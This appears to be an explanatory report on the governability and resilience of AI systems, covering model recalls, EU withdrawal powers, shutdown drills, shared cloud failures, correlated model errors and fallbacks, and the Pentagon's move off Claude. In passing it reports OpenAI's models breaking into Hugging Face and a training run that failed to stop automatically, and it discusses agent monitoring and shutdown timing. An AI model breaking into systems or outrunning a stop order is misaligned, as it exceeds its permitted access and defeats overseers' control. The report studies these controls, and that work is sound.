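A recall depends on knowing who has copies. When the Stanford Internet Observatory reported the abuse images in LAION-5B in December 2023, nobody could list all the image generators derived from the dataset.

LAION-5B is a list of web addresses and captions, and developers who use it download the images themselves. LAION, the German non-profit that made the list, took it offline the same month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched child protection groups' records of suspected abuse material. Anyone who still had the old list could compare the two and delete the same entries.

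This was a reasonable remedy for the dataset, but deleting links to images did not remove what models already trained on the dataset had learned from them. Also in August 2024, the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, describing this as the planned retirement of an old model. Other users who had copies put the model back online.

LAION could withdraw its own list quickly. It could also offer a correction to people with old copies, but only those who heard about it and cared would use it. Nobody could recall the models trained on the dataset, partly because publishers cannot retrieve open weights and partly because no complete list of the affected models appears to exist. With a record of each model's training data, investigators would at least have known whom to contact.

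### What European regulators can order

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, as Constantin explains. Article 93 of the AI Act grants this power and also allows the Commission to require a company to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found.

The Act distinguishes withdrawing an AI system, which means preventing further supply of it, from recalling it, which means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. It does not define either term separately for models. For a hosted model, either order would probably require the lab to stop serving European customers. The difference matters more for an open-weight model, because withdrawal would stop new downloads from the developer but leave existing copies running.

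Article 93 is poorly suited to the hospital's problem. The Commission's powers over models mainly cover breaches of the rules for general-purpose models and risks on a European scale, and a dosing fault in discharge letters might be neither. An order to withdraw the model also wouldn't bring back the previous version.

Article 79 gives national authorities a separate power over most other AI systems. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. An authority could use this power against the vendor's assistant, but few of the Act's rules apply to such an assistant until the postponed high-risk duties begin.

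### Repairing harm

Stopping a system does not undo what it has done. OpenAI sells access to models that can act as agents and monitors them for signs of misalignment. Its *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers that an agent may finish an action before the monitoring identifies a problem, and that "a stopped request does not undo earlier actions". It advises them to keep the records, compare what the agent did with what they asked for, and review any changes.

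The hospital group would similarly need to use its audit trail to find every letter the faulty model had checked, ask a pharmacist to recheck the doses, and contact the affected patients and their family doctors. If the trail recorded only the model's product name, staff would not know when the update arrived and might have to recheck months of letters.

Errors can also spread into other AI systems. Hopkins and colleagues note that companies increasingly train one system on another's output, which makes it hard to trace a result back to its source. The hospital's vendor trained its drafting model on old discharge letters. If the vendor trains the next version on this year's letters, it could learn wrong doses from those the faulty checker passed, even after the lab has fixed the checker.

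### Indicators of governability

An organisation can have every power in the earlier table on paper and still be too slow to use them. Six indicators would show how well they work in practice:

- Time to detection runs from the harmful event until a person or a monitoring system notices it.
- Time to decision runs from detection until someone entitled to act gives an order.
- Time to effect runs from the order until the system stops or changes.
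- Reach is the number of copies that obeyed the order divided by the number that were running.
- External confirmation is the share of orders whose effect an outsider can check without relying on the operator's word.
- Drill performance is the result of tests that the people and systems involved did not know about in advance.

The three times should stay separate because they have different remedies. A company that detects problems slowly needs better monitoring, while one that decides slowly may need to let a junior engineer stop a job without asking a manager. Detection took about 21 months from LAION-5B's release, so taking the dataset offline a week faster would have made little difference.

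A good result on one indicator can also hide a bad one on another. Control Room has a fast time to effect, but that figure does not measure how often the monitoring misses a problem. The hospital can immediately stop sending letters to the second lab and reach all of its own installations, while every other customer keeps using the faulty model.

### A drill with 50 installations

Suppose the vendor's assistant runs in 50 hospitals, and an outside assessor arranges a drill without warning the hospitals or the vendor's engineers. At a time the assessor chooses, the vendor sends all 50 installations an order to stop drafting letters. The results below are invented.

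| Time since the order | Installations stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 | 60% |
| 1 day | 46 | 92% |
| No answer at any time | 4 | 8% |

The median stopping time is midway between the times of the 25th and 26th installations to stop. Both stopped within ten minutes, so the vendor could truthfully advertise a median of ten minutes or less, and could have done so even if 20 installations had never responded. The average is no better, because four installations have no stopping time, and leaving them out would mean averaging only the installations the vendor could control.

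The problem shows up at higher percentiles. Within a day, 45 installations, or 90%, had stopped. But fewer than 48 ever stopped, so there is no time by which 95% had. The vendor should report the share that had stopped by several fixed times and the share that it never reached.

An installation that did not respond may be switched off, or it may still be drafting letters behind a firewall that blocks the vendor's messages. The vendor should count it as running until someone has checked. The vendor should also report how many letters each unresponsive installation produces, since four large hospitals could account for far more than 8% of the patients.

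The figure of 50 may be wrong, because it comes from the vendor's customer list. The assessor could compare this list with another source, such as the addresses that recently downloaded updates. If 40 installations appear in the download records and only 36 of them are on the customer list, the list covers 90% of the recorded installations. The true total would be about 50 ÷ 0.9, or 56, and the drill would have reached 46 of 56, which is 82%. This estimate assumes that being on one list does not affect an installation's chance of being on the other. An unlicensed copy that never downloads updates would be missing from both.

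One successful drill is weak evidence that the switch will work next time. Even if a switch works in 20 drills out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because a switch that fails that often would pass all 20 about one time in twenty. Drills should also cover difficult conditions, such as weekends and network faults, because a real emergency may happen under them.

### Who holds the stopwatch

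Few companies publish figures like these. A realistic drill interrupts a service that customers are paying for, and a poor result could hurt sales or help someone who is suing the company. An attacker could also learn from the figures how long they would have before anyone stopped them.

Outsiders who ask for the underlying records may not get them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two members of Congress asked the company about it. Constantin reports that OpenAI told them it was building automated shutdown, but did not send the logs.

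The company itself reported the 35-second figure for Control Room. It appears to be a limit that follows from the system's design, not the slowest result in a published series of tests. Such a limit is useful, but the training run in September was also supposed to stop automatically. When a company times itself, it can choose an easy job, warn the staff or leave out failed attempts. The result can mislead even if the company doesn't intend it to, because engineers naturally test a switch in the conditions they built it for.

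A witness can remove most of these choices. For example, an assessor inside OpenAI could start a harmless job in which a model keeps sending short messages directly to the assessor's own computer. At a random moment, the assessor would ask staff to stop the job through the usual process. The time between the request and the last message would include both human and technical delays. The assessor would publish every attempt, including failures.

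Outsiders can confirm some interventions without special access. Anyone beside a California freeway can see whether driverless Waymo cars are still using it, and European officials could check whether a hosted model was still available by sending it requests. Confirming that a company has stopped training a model is much harder, because the training happens inside its own data centres. A witness who watches one training job stop still has to trust the company that no other copy is running elsewhere.

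## What resilience means, and how shared dependencies undermine it

If the hospital group switches off the faulty checking model, family doctors will still need to know what drugs the patients sent home that afternoon are taking. Resilience is the degree to which a needed function continues, or returns in time, after a stated disturbance. A claim of resilience should therefore name the function, the disturbance, and how much loss is tolerable and for how long.

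For the hospital group, a complete claim might be that if any one cloud company fails for a day, every ward can still send letters with checked doses, 90% of them on time and the rest within 24 hours. The function is sending safe letters, so it continues if doctors go back to dictating them and a pharmacist checks the doses, even though the AI system has stopped working. The group might also cope well with a cloud failure, because everyone notices it, but badly with an update that makes the checking model worse, because nobody may notice for weeks.

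### Returning to normal and persisting through change

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes stability from resilience, which people still confuse. Stability is a system's ability to return to its old state after a temporary disturbance. Resilience is its ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships between its parts.

Holling's main example is the forest of eastern Canada, where an insect, the spruce budworm, periodically kills most of the mature fir trees. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch, and each outbreak gives those trees a chance to recover. The forest is unstable because its populations swing widely, but the swings keep all its species going. Holling also describes an Italian lake that hardly changed while the land around it turned from steppe to forest. The lake then changed suddenly, apparently because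 the Romans built a road nearby, and its long stability had given no sign of how close it was to its limit.

The idea later spread to fields such as critical infrastructure protection, as Lindseth recounts in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*. Some writers on AI use the term very broadly. Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* uses it to mean a society's ability to adapt to unexpected challenges from AI.

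Holling thought constancy matters most for a device designed for a narrow range of predictable conditions, and persistence matters most for a system that repeatedly faces unexpected ones. The second lab's checking service is more like the device, because when it fails, the hospital wants the same model back within minutes, giving the same answers. The hospital's whole process for producing safe letters is more like the forest. Over ten years the labs will retire their models and the vendor may go bankrupt, so the group cannot always restore the old arrangement and has to keep sending safe letters using different components.

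These aims can conflict. An assistant that never fails gives doctors no practice at writing letters without it.

### Reliability, redundancy and self-sufficiency

Resilience differs from reliability, which concerns how rarely something fails. A service that fails once in ten years is reliable, but if it takes a month to recover, a hospital that depends on it is not resilient. A robust system keeps working normally through a disturbance, while a resilient one may work badly for an hour and then recover. Redundancy means having spare components, which help only if they survive whatever disabled the original. Security protects a system from attackers, but many of the worst outages begin with an organisation's own mistake.

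National self-sufficiency also differs from resilience. Brackett describes a difficult choice for countries and companies between the redundancy that global suppliers offer and the control that domestic ones offer. A domestic cloud protects hospitals if a foreign government cuts off access. But if every hospital must use the same domestic cloud, one power failure could stop all their AI assistants at once.

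### "We have two suppliers, so we are resilient"

The hospital group already uses models from two labs, and a manager might take comfort in that. The argument needs four premises:

1. Either supplier can do the whole job alone.
2. Whatever stops one supplier will rarely stop the other.
3. When one supplier's model is wrong, the other's is usually right.
4. The hospital can switch suppliers before the delay does harm.

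The first premise is false for the assistant, because it needs one model to draft the letters and the other to check them. If each is down 0.5% of the time and they fail independently, at least one will be down about 1% of the time, or 87 hours a year, so the second supplier has roughly doubled the interruptions. To make the premise true, the vendor would have to set up each model to do both jobs. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another, so a contract with a second lab does not guarantee a working substitute. Whether staff can switch in time depends on how well they have prepared and rehearsed.

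Suppose the vendor has done this work, and letters stop only when both models are down. Each service is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the services fail independently, the chance that both are down at any moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025, which comes to about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose both services run in the same cloud, and cloud failures cause 0.2 of each service's 0.5 percentage points of downtime. Neither supplier's record looks any worse, but both services are down whenever the cloud is, which is 17.5 hours a year. Their other failures overlap by chance for about five minutes a year (0.003 × 0.003 × 8,760 hours), so the total is about 17.6 hours.

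| Arrangement | Time per year without a working model |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 43.8 hours |
| Two suppliers that fail independently | 13 minutes |
| Two suppliers in one cloud | 17.6 hours |
| Three suppliers in one cloud | 17.5 hours |

This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that were meant to back each other up. The second supplier is still worth having, since it removes 60% of the downtime. A third supplier in the same cloud would prevent only about five more minutes of downtime a year, while moving one of the first two to an unrelated cloud would prevent more than 17 hours. Even then, the services might not be fully independent, because customers who leave a failed service can overload the one they move to.

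### Where two suppliers turn into one

Two suppliers can share much more than a cloud, and each layer fails in its own way.

| Shared layer | Evidence of concentration | What a failure does |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | A handful of companies, above all TSMC | Existing chips keep working, but replacements may take months or years |
| Clouds | Nearly all AI deployments use large providers | Services can stop within minutes |
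| Base models | Many developers adapt the same few open-weight models | Descendants may inherit the same flaw |
| Software packages | AI projects rely on many of the same shared tools | A bad release can reach many systems within hours |

For base models, Brackett reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads from Hugging Face in 2025. Brackett also cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of the start-ups it sees building on open-source models use Chinese ones. The estimate is rough and reflects one investor's impression, but it suggests how a hospital could change vendors and still end up with a descendant of the same model.

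These figures don't give the probability that two particular suppliers share a dependency, but market shares would give a crude estimate. If two services choose their clouds independently, the chance that they choose the same one is the sum of the squared market shares. With invented shares of 30%, 20% and 10%, and many tiny companies making up the rest, that is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or about 14%. If one company has 90% of the market, the chance is at least 81%. Real suppliers often choose the same cloud for the same reasons, so the true chance is probably higher. The hospital group can avoid this guesswork by asking both labs which cloud and region they use.

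### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A cloud can fail even when its own parts have backups. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains an outage that began in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres late on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. DynamoDB is a database that many of Amazon's other cloud services need. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. One Amazon program plans which addresses to publish, and three independent copies of a second program publish them. The outage began in four steps:

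1. One copy was unusually slow to apply a plan, which became outdated in the meantime.
2. Another copy published a newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had checked that its plan was current, but only before it started.
4. The other copy deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the database was left with no addresses.

None of the three copies could repair the result, so engineers had to do it by hand. Amazon had put the copies in separate locations so that they would not fail together. That would have helped in a local power cut, but it didn't help here because the fault lay in how the copies interacted while doing the same job on the same records.

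Engineers restored the addresses after a little over two and a half hours, but most of the outage came afterwards. The system that manages Amazon's servers tried to reconnect so many of them at once that its attempts expired before they finished, and Amazon had no established procedure for that situation. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service. Servers already running stayed healthy, but for hours customers could not start new ones. A hospital that adds servers every morning would therefore have suffered more than a hospital that keeps its servers running overnight.

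Using a different region protected customers only partly. Some customers of another Amazon database could not log in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because the database relied on a login service in Virginia. According to Heise's *AWS Outage*, the messaging app Signal was also down for hours. An outage of fourteen and a half hours takes up 0.17% of a year, so one a year would account for most of the shared downtime in the hospital's example.

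### The November 2026 outages

Failures that occur close together may have separate causes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists outages at several large organisations within a week. Microsoft's email and workplace tools, including its AI assistant, failed worldwide on 11 November. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the next day.

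The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The companies also gave different explanations. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not involved. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

Security patches are a looser connection. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to fix them. The NSA said its network went down during scheduled maintenance, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had not come back up after the PHP patching. In November, a start-up used AI to find a flaw in Java, another very common language, and US authorities urged organisations to install the fix.

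A flaw in software that many organisations use therefore creates two shared risks. Attackers can exploit any organisation that hasn't installed the patch, and those that rush to install it may break their own systems in the same week. The hospital's two labs could have different owners and different clouds, yet install the same urgent update on the same night. The group could ask them to stagger such updates, but the lab that waited would be vulnerable for longer. A weakness in widely used cryptography could cause a similar rush on a larger scale.

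### When models make the same mistake

Two models can also fail together by giving the same wrong answer while both are running. The theory dates from 2021, when Kleinberg and Raghavan studied "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker separately, but its correlated failures can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

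*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using different models avoids the problem. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most right answers. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

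Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so they do not necessarily fail together more often overall. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection. A buyer who sees such agreement might suspect a shared origin that no bill of materials lists.

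Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade the answers of others. The grading models overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The hospital's checking model could approve a wrong dose for the same reason.

Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. The number of independent votes that *k* models are worth is roughly

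*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2 votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 71.8%.

Two other studies found much the same. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

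Correlations between pairs of models can also miss the worst cases, where every model fails at once. Suppose three models answer four questions. Each model gets a different one of the first three wrong, and all of them get the fourth wrong. In a second case, all three models get the first question right, and a different pair gets each of the others wrong. In both cases every model makes two mistakes and every pair shares one, but only the first case has a question that every model gets wrong.

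Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often all the models fail on the same question. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong 17 times, or 5.2%, while a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 cases are few, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, which is unsurprising when 67 models can guess. When Chen removed the answer options, which makes the test more like writing a discharge letter, all the models failed on 12.7% of the questions.

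### Are the questions just hard?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues had used and accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the apparent correlations shrank and some became slightly negative.

However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question will look hard if every model has learned the same wrong answer. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which are likely to have much in common, the correlation almost vanished. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the answer depends on which models and which definition of independence a researcher chooses.

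Kohli avoided part of this problem by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them. By this measure, question difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. But a question can be easy for people and hard for models, so this result is not conclusive either.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three older models to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions and found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The comparison with people is less helpful than it looks, because each error was the forecast minus the actual outcome, which was the same for all three models. Even models that always answered "50%" would have perfectly correlated errors.

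A dosing error that both models miss is equally dangerous to the patient whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A differently trained model might catch the error if both models learned the same false information, but the hospital needs a pharmacist if the case is hard for every model.

Imperfect independence can still be useful. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents to write 48 versions with various models and programming languages. Across a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared faults came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Taking a vote among three versions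 still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

This result looks better than those for panels partly because Ron and colleagues compared the trios with the average program, not the best one. A hospital that doesn't know which model is best could still gain from a vote. It should also check its prompts for ambiguity, because models given the same unclear prompt may make the same mistake.

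### The case for concentration

A hospital might still be safer with one large supplier. Large companies can afford more engineers and have more practice at repairing failures. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, says it has finished a "massive engineering effort" after its outages, including tools for making configuration changes more safely. A single supplier that is down 0.1% of the time would leave the hospital without a model for 8.8 hours a year, half as long as the two suppliers in one cloud. Using one supplier would also be simpler, and Noam notes in *Into the next generation of digital protection* that spreading work across several clouds is costly.

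But the large supplier's customers all fail together. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different supplier that is down 0.5% of the time. On average, half a hospital is affected at any moment, and its neighbours can usually help. If all 100 switch to the large supplier, the average falls to a tenth of a hospital, but for 8.8 hours a year all of them are down at once and no neighbour can help. That is probably a good trade for discharge letters, because a late letter does about as much harm whether or not other hospitals' letters are late, but it could be a terrible one for a system that directs ambulances.

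The evidence so far supports both sides. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) reports that the availability of the large clouds improved while their worst cases got worse. Google and Microsoft each had outages across several regions, which probably disrupted even customers who had planned to switch regions. Noam credits much of the improvement in communication networks' reliability to several parallel networks replacing monopolies. But customers of the same supplier can fare very differently. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers worldwide in 2024, Delta Air Lines was hit harder than its competitors. It had to reset more than 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled over 5,000 flights.

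Lists of famous outages cannot show whether large suppliers are less reliable than small ones. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) names Microsoft, AWS, Google, Verizon and Cloudflare, but a small supplier could fail every week without appearing on such a list. Better evidence would compare large and small suppliers of similar services on the hours lost per customer, the number of customers who lose service at once, the time taken to patch a known flaw, and how often patches cause outages. Given those figures, a hospital group might reasonably choose the largest supplier, while its regulator might reasonably try to stop every other hospital from choosing it too, because one outage would then affect them all.

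## Fallback arrangements and how to measure resilience

Large suppliers fail too, so the hospital group needs a plan for when its assistant stops working. A fallback arrangement is a prepared substitute, technical or human, that takes over when an organisation loses a component or supplier. The table lists five realistic arrangements for the assistant, with rough guesses of their switching times.

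| Fallback | Loss it covers | Time to switch | Running cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted model | An outage or withdrawal at the current lab | Minutes | Test requests and a second set of prompts | It shares a cloud with the first model |
| Stored open-weight model | The loss of any hosted model | Minutes if it is already running, otherwise hours | GPUs that mostly sit idle | No GPUs are free when the hospital needs them |
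| Assets in escrow | The vendor's bankruptcy | Weeks or months | An agent's yearly fee and test rebuilds | The deposit is old or incomplete |
| Rule-based mode | The loss of every model | Minutes | Upkeep of templates and dose limits | It misses errors that no rule describes |
| Trained staff | The loss of the whole assistant | Up to an hour | Training and regular practice | Too few people, or people out of practice |

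To switch to a second hosted model, the vendor's software has to detect the failed requests, send new ones to the other lab using prompts written for that lab's model, and resubmit the waiting letters. The switch takes minutes only if the group has already signed a contract with the other lab and cleared it to handle patients' data.

To switch to the stored model, engineers check the file's hash, load the weights onto a GPU and redirect requests to it. No provider can change or retire this copy. But during Amazon's 2025 outage, customers could not start new servers for hours, so a stored model that is not already running on a server may be useless in a cloud failure.

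Escrow protects against a slower loss, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. The vendor deposits its fine-tuned weights, prompts, source code and instructions with a neutral agent, and the contract lists the events that release them. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the hospital group proves the bankruptcy to the agent, collects the deposit, rebuilds the assistant and tests it. An outside engineer should try rebuilding the assistant from the deposit every year, because a deposit without working instructions is nearly useless. The second lab would probably refuse to deposit its own model's weights.

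In rule-based mode, someone turns the models off, and a simple program copies the patient's details and drug list into a template and checks each dose against the limits in the hospital's drug guidelines. A doctor writes the rest. The program would catch a 50 mg dose of a drug with a 10 mg limit, but it would miss a dose that is normal for most adults and dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys, unless it had a rule for that case.

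If everything fails, a manager declares the outage, doctors dictate the letters and a pharmacist checks the doses. Suppose a letter takes a doctor 4 minutes with the assistant and 15 without it. At 400 letters a day, the group would need another 73 hours of doctors' time each day, or about nine extra doctors, so it should decide in advance which letters can wait.

### Why another model is a poor drop-in substitute

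The first two fallbacks are harder than they look, even though both models accept and return text. Like an unannounced update, swapping models leaves the hospital with prompts, thresholds and filters tuned to the previous model. Cesarano and Monperrus add that other software may expect answers in a particular format.

Suppose the checking model gives each letter a risk score from 0 to 1, and the hospital holds back any letter above 0.8. With the current model, this catches 95 of 100 letters with dosing errors. A substitute might rank letters by risk just as well but give lower scores, so that only 60 of the 100 exceed 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might catch 96. If the hospital kept the old threshold, it would miss many more errors, and the system would keep running without any crash to alert staff.

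In ordinary software, a version number can indicate whether an update should work with existing programs. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that model weights have no equivalent. An update can be compatible with one customer's requests but not with another's.

Customers can sometimes pin a version, which means requesting a fixed, dated release instead of the provider's latest model. Pinning lets the hospital choose when to change, but only until the provider retires that release. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That promise is of little use to a hospital if the company no longer runs the model for customers.

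Retiring a model also destroys evidence of what used to work. To restore an old assistant, engineers need the combination of model, prompts and filters that someone tested together, and Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no lock file records it. Even the whole-system lock file they propose could not make a provider keep supplying an old version. To keep access to that version, the customer needs its own copy or a neutral registry whose history nobody can rewrite. A hosted model normally comes with neither, which is the best argument for the stored open-weight model, even if it is less capable.

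### What a tested switch requires

A vendor that has sent a few requests to a second model and received sensible answers has tested the connection. To test the fallback, the hospital group needs to know whether its wards could rely on the substitute for a day:

1. The group collects old letters, plants known dosing errors in some of them, and decides what share the substitute must catch.
2. The vendor adjusts the prompts, thresholds and filters for the substitute using other letters, then runs the test.
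3. The vendor stores the approved combination as a single set, with a hash for every part it holds.
4. The substitute handles a small share of real letters every week, so that an expired password or a changed format shows up early.
5. At a busy time, the vendor moves all the letters to the substitute and keeps them there for several hours.
6. The vendor switches back, and staff check that no letter went missing or went out twice.

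The test set has to be fairly large. If the substitute catches 190 of 200 planted errors, its measured rate is 95%, give or take about three percentage points. Catching 19 of 20 would give the same measured rate, but the true rate could be below 80%.

The group has to repeat the test whenever either model changes. A hosted fallback that passed in January may be a different model by June. A stored fallback will still be the same model, but the hospital's drugs and guidelines will have changed since the test.

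### When the fallback is a person

Staff can cover for the widest range of failures, provided they can still do the work themselves. Doctors who rely on an AI assistant may lose some of the skill they need when it stops working. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The study mainly compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least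 one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

| Examinations | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided adenoma detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A fall of that size matters to patients because a missed adenoma can grow into a cancer.

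The study cannot show that AI caused the decline in unaided detection. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Their patients may also have differed between the two periods. Detection with AI in the later period was lower than detection without it in the earlier one. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it would also fit a change in something besides unaided skill. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. A good replication would follow such a group over the same months.

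Finding growths on a moving image is a different skill from noticing a wrong dose in a letter, so the hospital shouldn't rely on the six-point figure. It could test its own doctors before introducing the assistant, and every year afterwards, by asking them to find planted errors in letters without AI help. Writing one letter a week without the assistant would take each doctor about 11 extra minutes and would keep the old procedure familiar. New doctors need more than this, because they may never have learned to do the job unaided.

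### How the Pentagon lost Claude

In 2026 the US government ordered its Defense Department to replace an AI model it relied on. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised in classified settings. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, recalled realising after a military operation in January that the department depended on one software provider "without another alternative".

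The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the instructions that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued after Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months.

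Other agencies had much less time. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and on 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A hospital would want to map its dependencies and find alternatives before it lost its supplier.

For the Defense Department, the deadline kept moving. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces the changes.

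| Instruction | Deadline for removing Claude |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's order of 27 February | 27 August |
| First memo from the chief information officer, early March | 2 September |
| Second memo, 2 April | 29 September |

The first memo allowed exemptions for essential national security work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). CBS News reports that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and that only the chief information officer could grant an exemption. The rule was prudent, but by making it the Pentagon also acknowledged that some critical work might have no fallback.

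Part of the difficulty was the tuning that Cesarano and Monperrus describe. Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude. The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. In mid-March, the department's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* adds that any replacement had to pass strict security reviews and that users had spent months learning how Claude tends to fail.

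Finding every use of Claude was another problem. The Air Force did not issue its own removal order until 21 May, and in July its research laboratory told contractors to report any Anthropic products in their systems by 1 August. Breaking Defense notes that software companies often build on one another's products, so a user may not know that an application relies on Claude. A bill of materials would have been more useful than a spare model for finding these uses.

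Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. ChatGPT and Grok had also joined Google's Gemini on the department's GenAI.mil portal on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). In early October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The replacement had taken about seven months.

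Michael had good reason to describe the move as a success, and the department has published no test comparing the old and new models on the same tasks. His admission that the department's earlier reliance on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, is more credible because it reflects badly on his own department.

The courts reached different conclusions because the government designated Anthropic under two laws, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. On 27 August the California court ruled one designation unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October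 to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to the rehearing. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the department might not use Claude again, because the California court accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

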